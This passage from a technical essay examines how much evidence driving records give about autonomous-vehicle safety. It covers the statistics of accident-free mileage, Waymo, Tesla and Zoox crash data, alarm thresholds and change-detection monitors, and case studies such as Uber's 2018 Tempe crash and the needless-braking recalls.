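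Let *p* be the highest acceptable accident rate, *g* a stricter design goal, and *c* the initial confidence that the rate is no higher than *g*. The least favourable prior puts probability *c* exactly at *g* and the rest just above *p*. After *n* miles without an accident, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is then at least

*c* exp(−*gn*) / [*c* exp(−*gn*) + (1 − *c*) exp(−*pn*)]

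Suppose *p* is the human death rate and *g* is a tenth of it. With an initial confidence of 90%, the result reaches 95% after about 76 million miles without a death. With an initial confidence of 50%, it takes about 300 million. The method can therefore reduce the mileage needed only to the extent that there was good evidence before the driving started.

A record of driving without accidents is more useful for predicting the next short stretch of driving than a much longer one. Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini have studied this for early deployment, where a company drives a little, sees no accident and then drives more. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system will never cause a particular kind of accident, and know nothing about how often it will if they are wrong. After *n* miles without one, the probability of such an accident is at most about 0.4% over the next *n*/10 miles,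 2.6% over the next *n* miles, and 7% over the next 10*n* miles. The record therefore supports a small expansion well and a large one much less. It cannot show that the initial 90% was justified, and the calculation no longer applies if the system or its surroundings change.

### Why updates and new roads weaken old evidence

Learned controllers are changed often, and retraining one can alter its response to any input. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) points out that retraining leaves no record that engineers could use to check the changes. Tests of an unchanged part, such as the brakes, may still be valid after retraining, but earlier crash statistics may not be, because they depend on the controller's choices.

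A separate safety system, such as a simple monitor that brakes when the controller is about to hit something, does not solve this problem. The share of hazards the monitor catches, called its coverage, can change when the controller is retrained, so engineers cannot reliably predict the new accident rate by multiplying the new hazard rate by (1 − the old coverage). Suppose the old controller caused 100 hazards per million kilometres and the monitor caught 95 of them, leaving five accidents. If a retrained controller causes only 40 hazards over the same distance, but mostly of kinds the monitor handles badly, and the monitor catches 34, accidents rise to six even though the controller has improved.

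Terrosi and colleagues tested whether improving a controller can make its safety monitor less effective, using a simulated car with an end-to-end network and a lidar-based monitor. They saved the network at several stages of training and drove each version until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed each crash with the monitor allowed to brake during the last two seconds. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that further training could even make the controller safer on its own but the whole car less safe. The network was immature by commercial standards, so the study shows only that the effect is possible. Even so, every change to the controller invalidates the old estimate of the monitor's coverage.

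A large fleet can quickly rebuild some kinds of evidence after a new release. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the company drove about 100 million miles in the following six months, or about 17 million a month. If a new release ran for a month with no deaths, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 18 deaths per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human average. But at Waymo's usual rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, there would be about 11 such crashes in the same month, so a tripling would be noticeable. Common failures therefore show up within weeks, but a release may be replaced before its rare failures do.

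Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a failure of this kind in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, says the software used on Zoox's driverless cars since 23 April might not detect heavy smoke. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* traces the recall to an incident on 20 June in which nobody was hurt. The software had by then been on public roads for about two months.

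New road types create a similar gap in the evidence, even when the software hasn't changed. Waymo leaves motorways out of its crash comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Records from city streets give little information about merging at high speed or the danger of stopping in a lane with 65 mph traffic behind.

### Confidence scores and alarms at launch

The same shortage of evidence affects a controller's confidence scores and alarms. Engineers usually choose an alarm threshold by running the system on test data and looking for a level that catches enough real hazards without too many false alarms. If the test data contain 30 real hazards and the alarm catches all of them, it could still miss up to about 10% of hazards in use, by the rule of three.

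False alarms are easier to measure because test data contain many ordinary scenes, but those scenes come from particular places and seasons. Suppose an alarm's scores for ordinary scenes follow a bell curve, and engineers set the threshold so that one ordinary scene in 1,000 sets it off. If scenes in a new city raise the scores by one standard deviation, about 18 in 1,000 will set it off. If they lower the scores, the alarm may miss real hazards. Conformal calibration, a method of setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, has the same weakness if new cases do not resemble the test cases. Koopman notes that learned systems tend to be overconfident in the unusual cases where they should request help.

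Test data gathered with a safety driver, an employee at the wheel who can take over, also don't show what the car would have done after a takeover, so engineers have to reconstruct it. Because drivers take over when a scene looks dangerous, the data contain few examples of a hazard playing out without intervention. Removing the driver also changes the consequences of errors. A missed hazard that used to end in a takeover can now end in a crash, and a false alarm can leave an empty car stopped in traffic.

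The right threshold for requesting confirmation also depends on the size of the fleet. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, and their requests for confirmation piled up.

### What the fleet records show

Waymo has the most informative record. Its most recent peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes and mileage for human drivers across eleven crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

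Waymo now applies the same method to its 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It takes its own crashes from federally mandated reports. For human drivers, it uses crash records from the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It assumes that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. The table shows the main types of injury crash, regardless of fault.

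| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
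| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, also found a large reduction. Its researchers read the reports on crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones an ordinary person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

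The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had only begun limited service in 2024, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, over 21 million miles. The two studies count different crashes, so this does not prove that the cars improved, but it shows that a small early sample can establish little about a new city.

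The choice of human drivers for comparison probably does not explain most of Waymo's advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes an insurance study over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

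Empty cars are a more serious complication because they leave fewer people to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in the federal crash reports had no passenger. In a sample of more severe crashes, 28% of those involving automated cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Occupancy accounted for about 42% of this gap. Waymo counters that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle were also down 82%.

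Jang's study compares the mix of crash types rather than the number of crashes per mile, so it can include companies that do not publish their mileage. A language model sorted the written crash reports into the categories used for human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and collisions involving a turn across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Abrupt braking by the automated cars could partly explain this. But *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS results, found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers.

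Tesla's early record is much smaller. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) describes a service that began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor on board. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, reports that the fleet drove roughly 800,000 paid miles and cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate. With only 14 crashes, chance alone gives that estimate a 95% confidence interval of about one crash every 34,000 to 105,000 miles. The comparison with human drivers is also uncertain because companies report minor crashes more completely than people do, but the safety monitors may have prevented some crashes that the cars would have had alone.

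Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* lists crashes from the first months, including one with a cyclist, one with an animal, and one while reversing at 6 mph. More recently, EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) reported two incidents between mid-June and mid-July 2026. In both, another driver hit a stationary Tesla that had no safety monitor. Without the mileage for that month, nobody can tell whether the crash rate fell.

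Zoox does not publish its mileage, so there is no crash rate for it. The IIHS researchers counted ten police-reportable crashes involving its vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Its recalls show some of the ways its cars fail, but without the miles driven, the frequency of these failures remains unknown. Carrier Management (2025) describes a crash in which a Zoox car expected another car to move forward, steered to the right and hit the other car when it stopped. eWEEK's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls 332 US Vehicles Due to Software Glitch* (2025) reports a recall in December 2025 because cars were crossing into oncoming lanes near intersections, the company's third software recall in eight months. *Zoox, Inc. Safety Recalls*, an unofficial listing of federal data, counts five recalls in 2025 and 2026.

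### What an average crash rate hides

The Waymo results are strong evidence that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they have driven. But the overall crash rate can hide a severe weakness in a rare situation, because each situation counts only in proportion to its share of the miles. Suppose one mile in 1,000 passes an active emergency scene, and that on those miles Waymo's cars had injury crashes at 50 times the average human rate for all miles. If they kept their present rate everywhere else, their overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, still 77% below the human average.

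The comparison leaves out some harm. Waymo counts a crash in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but not a crash in which nothing touches its car, even if the car may have contributed. The human data also leave out vehicles that may have contributed without being touched, so the exclusion is fair, but it can hide the effects of blocking a road or forcing others to swerve. Crossing into an empty oncoming lane also adds nothing to the crash rate. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results provide almost no evidence about winter driving.

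The published confidence intervals also treat crashes as independent events. That is reasonable for ordinary collisions, but a power cut, an earthquake or a faulty software release can affect hundreds of cars at once. Years of separate, uneventful trips provide little information about such events. For reasons like these, Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats a reduction in average harm as only the starting point for judging whether a system is safe enough.

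## Why waiting and acting early both carry risk

A controller that waits for better evidence has less distance left to stop, while one that acts early brakes for many things that turn out to be harmless. We can estimate how large each effect can be with simple arithmetic.

### What half a second costs

A car travelling at speed *v* that starts to brake after a delay *t*, and then slows at a steady rate *a*, needs a stopping distance of

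*v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A vehicle travelling at 17.9 m/s (40 mph) on a dry road takes about 27 metres to stop once it starts braking firmly at 6 m/s². Each half second of delay before braking adds about 9 metres.

Suppose a stationary obstacle is 35 metres ahead. If the car brakes at once, it stops with 8 metres to spare, so it can wait up to 0.46 seconds and still avoid the obstacle. With a delay of half a second, it hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s (6 mph). With a delay of one second, it hits at 10.7 m/s (24 mph), and with a second and a half, at 14.9 m/s (33 mph). The impact speed climbs steeply because brakes remove the same amount of energy in every metre, so a car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops. A car that brakes too late hits the obstacle before it reaches those metres.

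The calculation also depends on knowing the condition of the road. If the surface is wet and the car can decelerate at only 4 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop and hits the obstacle even if it brakes without delay.

Acting ahead gives the controller much more time to decide. If the car has already slowed to 13.4 m/s (30 mph), braking takes 15 metres, and the controller has 1.5 seconds instead of 0.46. But the car must then slow down many times when no obstacle appears. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes the same trade-off in systems that warn a human driver of a collision. An earlier warning gives the driver more time but is more likely to be unnecessary, and frequent unnecessary warnings reduce the driver's trust.

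### How likely a hazard must be to justify acting

Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, *C*_F the cost of acting needlessly and *C*_M the cost of missing a real hazard. If the controller acts, it pays *C*_F whenever there is no hazard, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*_F. If it carries on, the expected cost is *pC*_M. Acting is cheaper when *pC*_M is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*_F, which rearranges to

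*p* > *C*_F/(*C*_F + *C*_M)

If missing a hazard is 100 times as bad as acting needlessly, the controller should act whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. It should therefore brake for something that is 98% likely to be harmless. If acting needlessly is much worse than missing a hazard, the threshold is high. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at 80%.

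This derivation assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a share *e*, the threshold becomes *C*_F/(*C*_F + *eC*_M). When the car is so close that braking would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises from 1% to 9%. So a controller that has waited too long needs stronger evidence to justify braking.

The rule also requires an accurate probability. Suppose the true probability of a hazard in an unfamiliar kind of scene is 5%, but a miscalibrated model estimates it at 0.5%. That is below the 1% threshold, so the controller carries on. If *C*_F is 1 and *C*_M is 100, braking in 1,000 such scenes would have a total cost of 950, from 950 needless stops. Carrying on has a total cost of 5,000, from 50 missed hazards. The controller applies the rule correctly, but the wrong probability makes the total cost more than five times what it would be with braking.

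*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical screening example in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the right probability threshold is one third. Using this threshold instead of the usual 50% reduces the expected loss by 17.4%. But an overconfident model estimates a true probability of 40% as 22.9%, which falls below the threshold, and the entire reduction is lost.

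If engineers know that a model is miscalibrated, they can correct its probabilities or adjust the threshold, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends. Both remedies require examples from the scenes in question. By the rule of three, engineers need about 60 encounters without a hazard just to rule out, with 95% confidence, a true hazard probability of 5% or more, and a newly deployed fleet may not have had that many.

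A model can also overestimate the probability. If the true probability is 0.1% and the model's estimate is 2%, the controller brakes when it should not. The loss from each mistake is at most *C*_F, but these mistakes can be frequent because harmless encounters are far more common than dangerous ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a hazard, and a detector catches 99% of hazards but also raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless encounters. In a million encounters, the detector catches 99 of the 100 hazards and raises 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 encounters. About 99% of its 10,098 alarms are therefore false.

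If a needless action counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed hazard still counts as 100, braking at every alarm from this detector is slightly worse than ignoring them all. Braking every time results in 9,999 units from false alarms and 100 from the one missed hazard, a total of 10,099, while ignoring every alarm results in 10,000. Catching all 100 hazards would reduce the 10,099 by only 100, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce it to about 1,100.

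Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. The false-alarm rate limits the performance of such software more than the detection rate does. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) had already applied the argument to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They showed that because collisions are rare, even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate may be right only a small proportion of the times it sounds.

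Current monitors for learned controllers have this problem too. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated a break-even false-alarm rate for robot failure monitors, above which acting on the alarms does more harm than good. For a robot model called OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25% and the break-even rate was 1.01%. For another model, π0.5, the actual rate was 7.04% and the break-even rate was 0.45%. Even for an ideal monitor that caught every failure at the first step, the break-even rate would be only about 2% to 3%. It is lower for a real monitor, which misses some failures and notices others late, after the robot has already wasted much of its effort.

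There is not yet enough driving data to test monitors at realistic false-alarm rates. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared monitors at rates from one false alarm every two minutes to two a minute. Even the lowest rate would mean 300 false alarms in a ten-hour day. The test recordings contained only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate such as one an hour.

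False alarms can outnumber true ones even where errors are common. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a network that helps aircraft land made errors on about 20% of the test images. A monitor for out-of-distribution images caught errors on about 4% of all images and raised false alarms on 15%. Whether the monitor is worth using depends on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm matters little if the system only skips one image and waits for the next, but much more if the aircraft abandons its landing.

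Regulators have to consider both kinds of error. NHTSA's rule on automatic emergency braking includes procedures for testing false activation as well as pedestrian detection.

### Trading delay against false alarms

The detector in the last example makes one yes-or-no decision per encounter. A car usually receives a series of readings and can combine them, which reduces false alarms but takes time. The mathematical theory of this trade-off is called quickest change detection.

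Suppose that several times a second, a monitor measures the error in the car's forecasts of other vehicles' movements. In familiar conditions, these errors follow a distribution *f*₀. At some unknown moment the car enters a different kind of scene, and after that the errors follow a different distribution, *f*₁. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after that moment and rarely before it.

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the theory back to quality control in factories. Walter Shewhart's control charts compared each measurement separately with fixed limits, which made them slow to reveal a small change. E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements. His method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, starts with *W*₀ = 0 and updates the sum after each reading *x*ₙ:

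*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln[*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ)])

The monitor raises an alarm when the sum *W*ₙ reaches a threshold *b*. A reading raises the sum if it is more likely under *f*₁ than under *f*₀ and lowers it if it is less likely. The sum never falls below zero, so a long uneventful drive cannot push it so low that it would hide a later change.

For example, suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the change moves their average from 0 to 1. The logarithm is then *x*ₙ − 0.5. If the readings are 0.2, −0.4, 1.1, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.8, the sum goes 0, 0, 0.6, 1.7, 2.1, 3.4. With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes at the sixth reading, although no single reading is extreme.

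No method has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change. A monitor that always raises an alarm at the hundredth reading has no delay at all if the change happens to come then. Gary Lorden therefore proposed judging a method by its worst case, meaning its average delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the most misleading earlier readings. Under Lorden's criterion, the best method is the one with the smallest worst-case delay among those that keep false alarms below a chosen rate. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard if the readings are independent and both distributions are known. When false alarms are rare, its delay is approximately

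|ln *α*| / *D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀)

readings, where *α* is the number of false alarms per reading. *D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount that each reading adds to the sum after the change. It measures how easily the data distinguish the new situation from the old one.

In the bell-curve example, the divergence is 0.5. If engineers allow one false alarm per 1,000 readings, which is one every 100 seconds at ten readings a second, the delay is about 14 readings, or 1.4 seconds. If they allow only one per million readings, or about one every 28 hours, the delay doubles to 2.8 seconds. False alarms become a thousand times rarer, but at 40 mph the car travels 25 metres in the extra 1.4 seconds, almost its whole braking distance.

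Albert Shiryaev's version of the problem combines both errors into one quantity to minimize, the expected delay plus a penalty multiplied by the probability of a false alarm. The best monitor raises an alarm once the probability that the change has already happened passes a threshold, much like the rule for acting on a hazard. But engineers must supply a probability distribution for when the change will come, and they have little basis for one early in deployment.

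### When the new situation has no model

CUSUM needs to know *f*₁, and for a novel situation nobody does. Engineers can estimate *f*₀ from test drives. For *f*₁ they have to substitute a guess, *f̂*₁. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, show that after the change each reading then adds, on average,

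*D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀) − *D*(*f*₁‖*f̂*₁)

This is positive only if the guess is closer to the truth than the description of normal conditions. If it is negative, the sum keeps falling back towards zero, and the monitor may run for a very long time without raising an alarm.

A monitor designed for a large change can miss a moderate one. If errors follow a bell curve and their average rises by *η* when the engineers assumed a rise of *κ*, each reading adds *κ*(*η* − *κ*/2) on average, which is positive only if *κ* is less than twice *η*. Guo and colleagues tested a true shift of 2.5 with three assumed shifts. The monitor detected the change with an assumed shift of 1 but failed with 5 and 10. The formula gives averages of 2, 0 and −25 for these cases, though the agreement is only approximate because their error data follow a more complicated distribution.

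Engineers can guard against this by designing the monitor for the smallest shift that matters. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) explains that this generally makes it slower than a monitor built on the true distributions. Guo and Su (2025) measured the difference in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their monitor took 8.2 steps to detect a change when the new distribution was fully known, 9.1 when only its average and spread were known, and 12.4 when nothing about it was known. The false-alarm rate stayed about the same.

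These results are encouraging, but the researchers created the changes by slightly altering recorded vehicle tracks. The method for unknown distributions assumes that errors grow by at least a chosen amount, so it offers no protection when the forecasts stay accurate but the planner misjudges what to do. A monitor also has to wait three seconds to fully score a three-second forecast.

Successive readings on the road are not independent either. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work of the statistician Tze Leung Lai, who extended the theory to dependent data. For such data, the theory's guarantees hold only approximately, in the limit as false alarms become very rare.

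### When no action is safe by default

The actions discussed so far remove the hazard if it is real and are only a nuisance if it is not. Many designs rely on such an action. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) describes a car that normally relies on learned forecasts of where a pedestrian will walk. When a monitor finds the forecasts unreliable, the car switches to avoiding every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed. In the paper's simulations, the car never hit the pedestrian. But the guarantee holds only if the assumed maximum speed is right, which requires the car to have recognised what it is avoiding, because a maximum chosen for someone on foot is too low for someone on an electric scooter.

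Every action a car can take is dangerous in some circumstances. Hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a vehicle moves slightly to avoid debris, and the car behind wrongly predicts a lane change, brakes suddenly and is hit from behind. Remaining stopped can leave a car in the path of traffic or beside a fire, steering can take it into a cyclist it has not detected, and carrying on can take it into the original hazard.

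Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, describes a case in which a standard safety response fails. A car follows another at a distance that is safe if the leader brakes, but the leader instead swerves around a broken-down truck. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (67 mph) and can brake at 6 m/s², and the follower reacts in half a second. A gap of 15 metres is enough if the leader brakes, because both cars need the same distance once they are braking. To stop for the truck, the follower needs 90 metres. If the leader swerves 20 metres before the truck, the follower has only 35 metres, because the designers chose the gap for a leader that brakes.

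Wolf's other case is an off-road vehicle climbing a slope. It slows down when it detects an obstacle, then loses its grip, begins to slide and may roll over. Hitting the obstacle and stopping later, on better ground, may do less harm.

In such cases a single threshold is not enough. The controller has to compare the expected cost of each action *a* over all the possible situations *s*:

Σₛ *p*(*s*) *C*(*a*, *s*)

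*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out that the list of actions need not match the list of diagnoses, and may include declining to decide.

Suppose a car at 40 mph detects a pale shape across its lane. It could be a person, an empty plastic bag, or smoke from a vehicle burning at the roadside. In the bag case, a lorry is following closely. The penalties in the table are invented and scaled so that needless braking on an empty road is 1.

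| Action | Person in the lane | Empty bag, lorry close behind | Smoke from a roadside fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Brake hard, then move on when the lane looks clear | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Stop and wait for remote assistance | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Steer into the next lane | 40 | 10 | 2 |

The best action is to wait for the person, continue over the bag and steer away from the fire. Braking hard is never the best action, but if the three situations are equally likely, it has the lowest expected loss, at 15. The expected loss is about 17 for steering, 31 for waiting and 43 for continuing.

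The lorry also means the controller must be surer that the shape is a person before it brakes. If the shape is either a person or the bag, and the controller can only brake or continue, braking is better once the probability of a person exceeds about 17%, compared with about 1% on an empty road.

A wrong diagnosis can make the most cautious-looking action the worst. Suppose the controller assigns a probability of 90% to a person and 5% to each of the other two possibilities. Stopping and waiting then has the lowest expected cost, 6.3, just below braking at 6.5. But if the shape is smoke, the car waits beside a fire at a cost of 60, compared with 30 for driving on and 2 for changing lanes. The pale shape could also be a sheet of ice, which is not in the table. Braking hard and steering may then both send the car into a slide, a risk the calculation leaves out.

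## Late braking, needless braking and stopping in the road

Companies that run automated cars have faced this trade-off on public roads. In 2018, Uber's test cars waited a second before responding to an emergency, a delay meant to limit false alarms, and one killed a pedestrian. Cars from Cruise and Zoox later braked hard when they didn't need to, and other road users ran into them from behind. One of Waymo's cars drove into a flood it had detected, and others stopped in traffic while they waited for a person to confirm they could go.

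### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, but there was no crosswalk there. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with one employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had determined at each moment. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

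| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
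| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Software usually works out where an object is heading by comparing its positions at successive moments. Uber's software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Without them it had no direction, so it relied on an assumption about the new class. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually travel along the lane. Neither assumption would predict that Herzberg was about to cross in front of the car. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it detected that person continuously and kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

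A person wheeling a bicycle looks partly like a cyclist, which may explain some of the changes in classification. But a list of her positions, kept regardless of how the software classified her, would have shown that she was crossing. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, almost the width of two lanes on that road.

### How a cure for false alarms delayed braking

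The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer steer around her. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency like this one, a procedure called action suppression delayed braking for one second to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the person at the wheel time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

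After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. An emergency by definition already needed more braking than the limits allowed, and a second later the car would be even closer. So the software would not brake hard unless the hazard had moved or the car had found a way round it. In Tempe, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the delay. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

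The stopping-distance formula gives a rough idea of how much each fault mattered. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency, it would have hit her at about 17 mph, but Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have kept the impact speed at 30 mph or more. If the software had instead recognised the danger 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first classified her as a bicycle, the car would have been just under 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within both limits. So the delay made the crash somewhat more severe, but the car failed to avoid it because the software had ignored her earlier movements.

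Uber relied on the employee at the wheel to make up for the delay, but the software gave her no alert when action suppression began. From about six seconds before impact until one second before, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Uber had recently stopped putting a second employee in each car, and had designed its system to switch off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while the software was driving.

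The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing causes. It also found that supervising automation typically leads to long periods of distraction, so Uber's safeguard against late braking depended on attention that people tend to lose in that role.

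Other evidence suggests that Uber was trying to reduce needless braking. Streetsblog (2018) cited a report in The Information, based on two anonymous sources, that Uber had "tuned" its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also cited the journalist Timothy Lee, who linked the choice to passenger comfort and to Uber's goal of carrying paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year. The anonymous claim is weaker evidence than the car's own data, but the software did classify Herzberg as an unidentified object for part of the approach. Uber's crash record may also have made late braking look like a minor problem. According to Smart Cities Dive, its cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves since September 2016, and had been the striking vehicle in only two.

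After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow maximum braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second employee back in each car and began monitoring their attention in real time.

### Needless hard braking

Uber had reason to worry about needless braking because it can also injure people. At 30 mph, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes as hard as the car in front needs a gap of about 13 metres. Motorcyclists and cyclists often ride closer than this, and they have little protection in a collision.

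The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has investigated three companies over this problem. The table shows how many vehicles each investigation covered.

| Company | Investigation | Vehicles | Collisions | Injuries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | December 2022 to August 2024 | 1,194 | 10 | 4 | Recall |
| Zoox | May 2024 to March 2025 | 258 | 4 | 3 | Recall |
| Tesla | February 2022 to June 2026 | 695,000 | 0 | 0 | Closed without a recall |

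NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after three reports that its cars had braked hard as someone approached quickly from behind, and had been hit. Cruise later closed, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), investigators examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The 7,632 events include all braking above certain thresholds, whether or not it was appropriate.

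Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three causes of the needless braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, the car's sensors could become less precise at such short range, or the software could respond wrongly to an apparent risk ahead. Cruise updated its perception, prediction and planning software. It identified eight collisions that might be related, but disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and filed the recall at the agency's request. Cruise had told NHTSA that unexpected braking was much rarer in its cars than in cars driven by people.

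The Zoox investigation began with two collisions in April 2024, which Zoox described in its recall filing. Both involved test cars with a safety driver on board. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist to one side. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that the software could brake too hard when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

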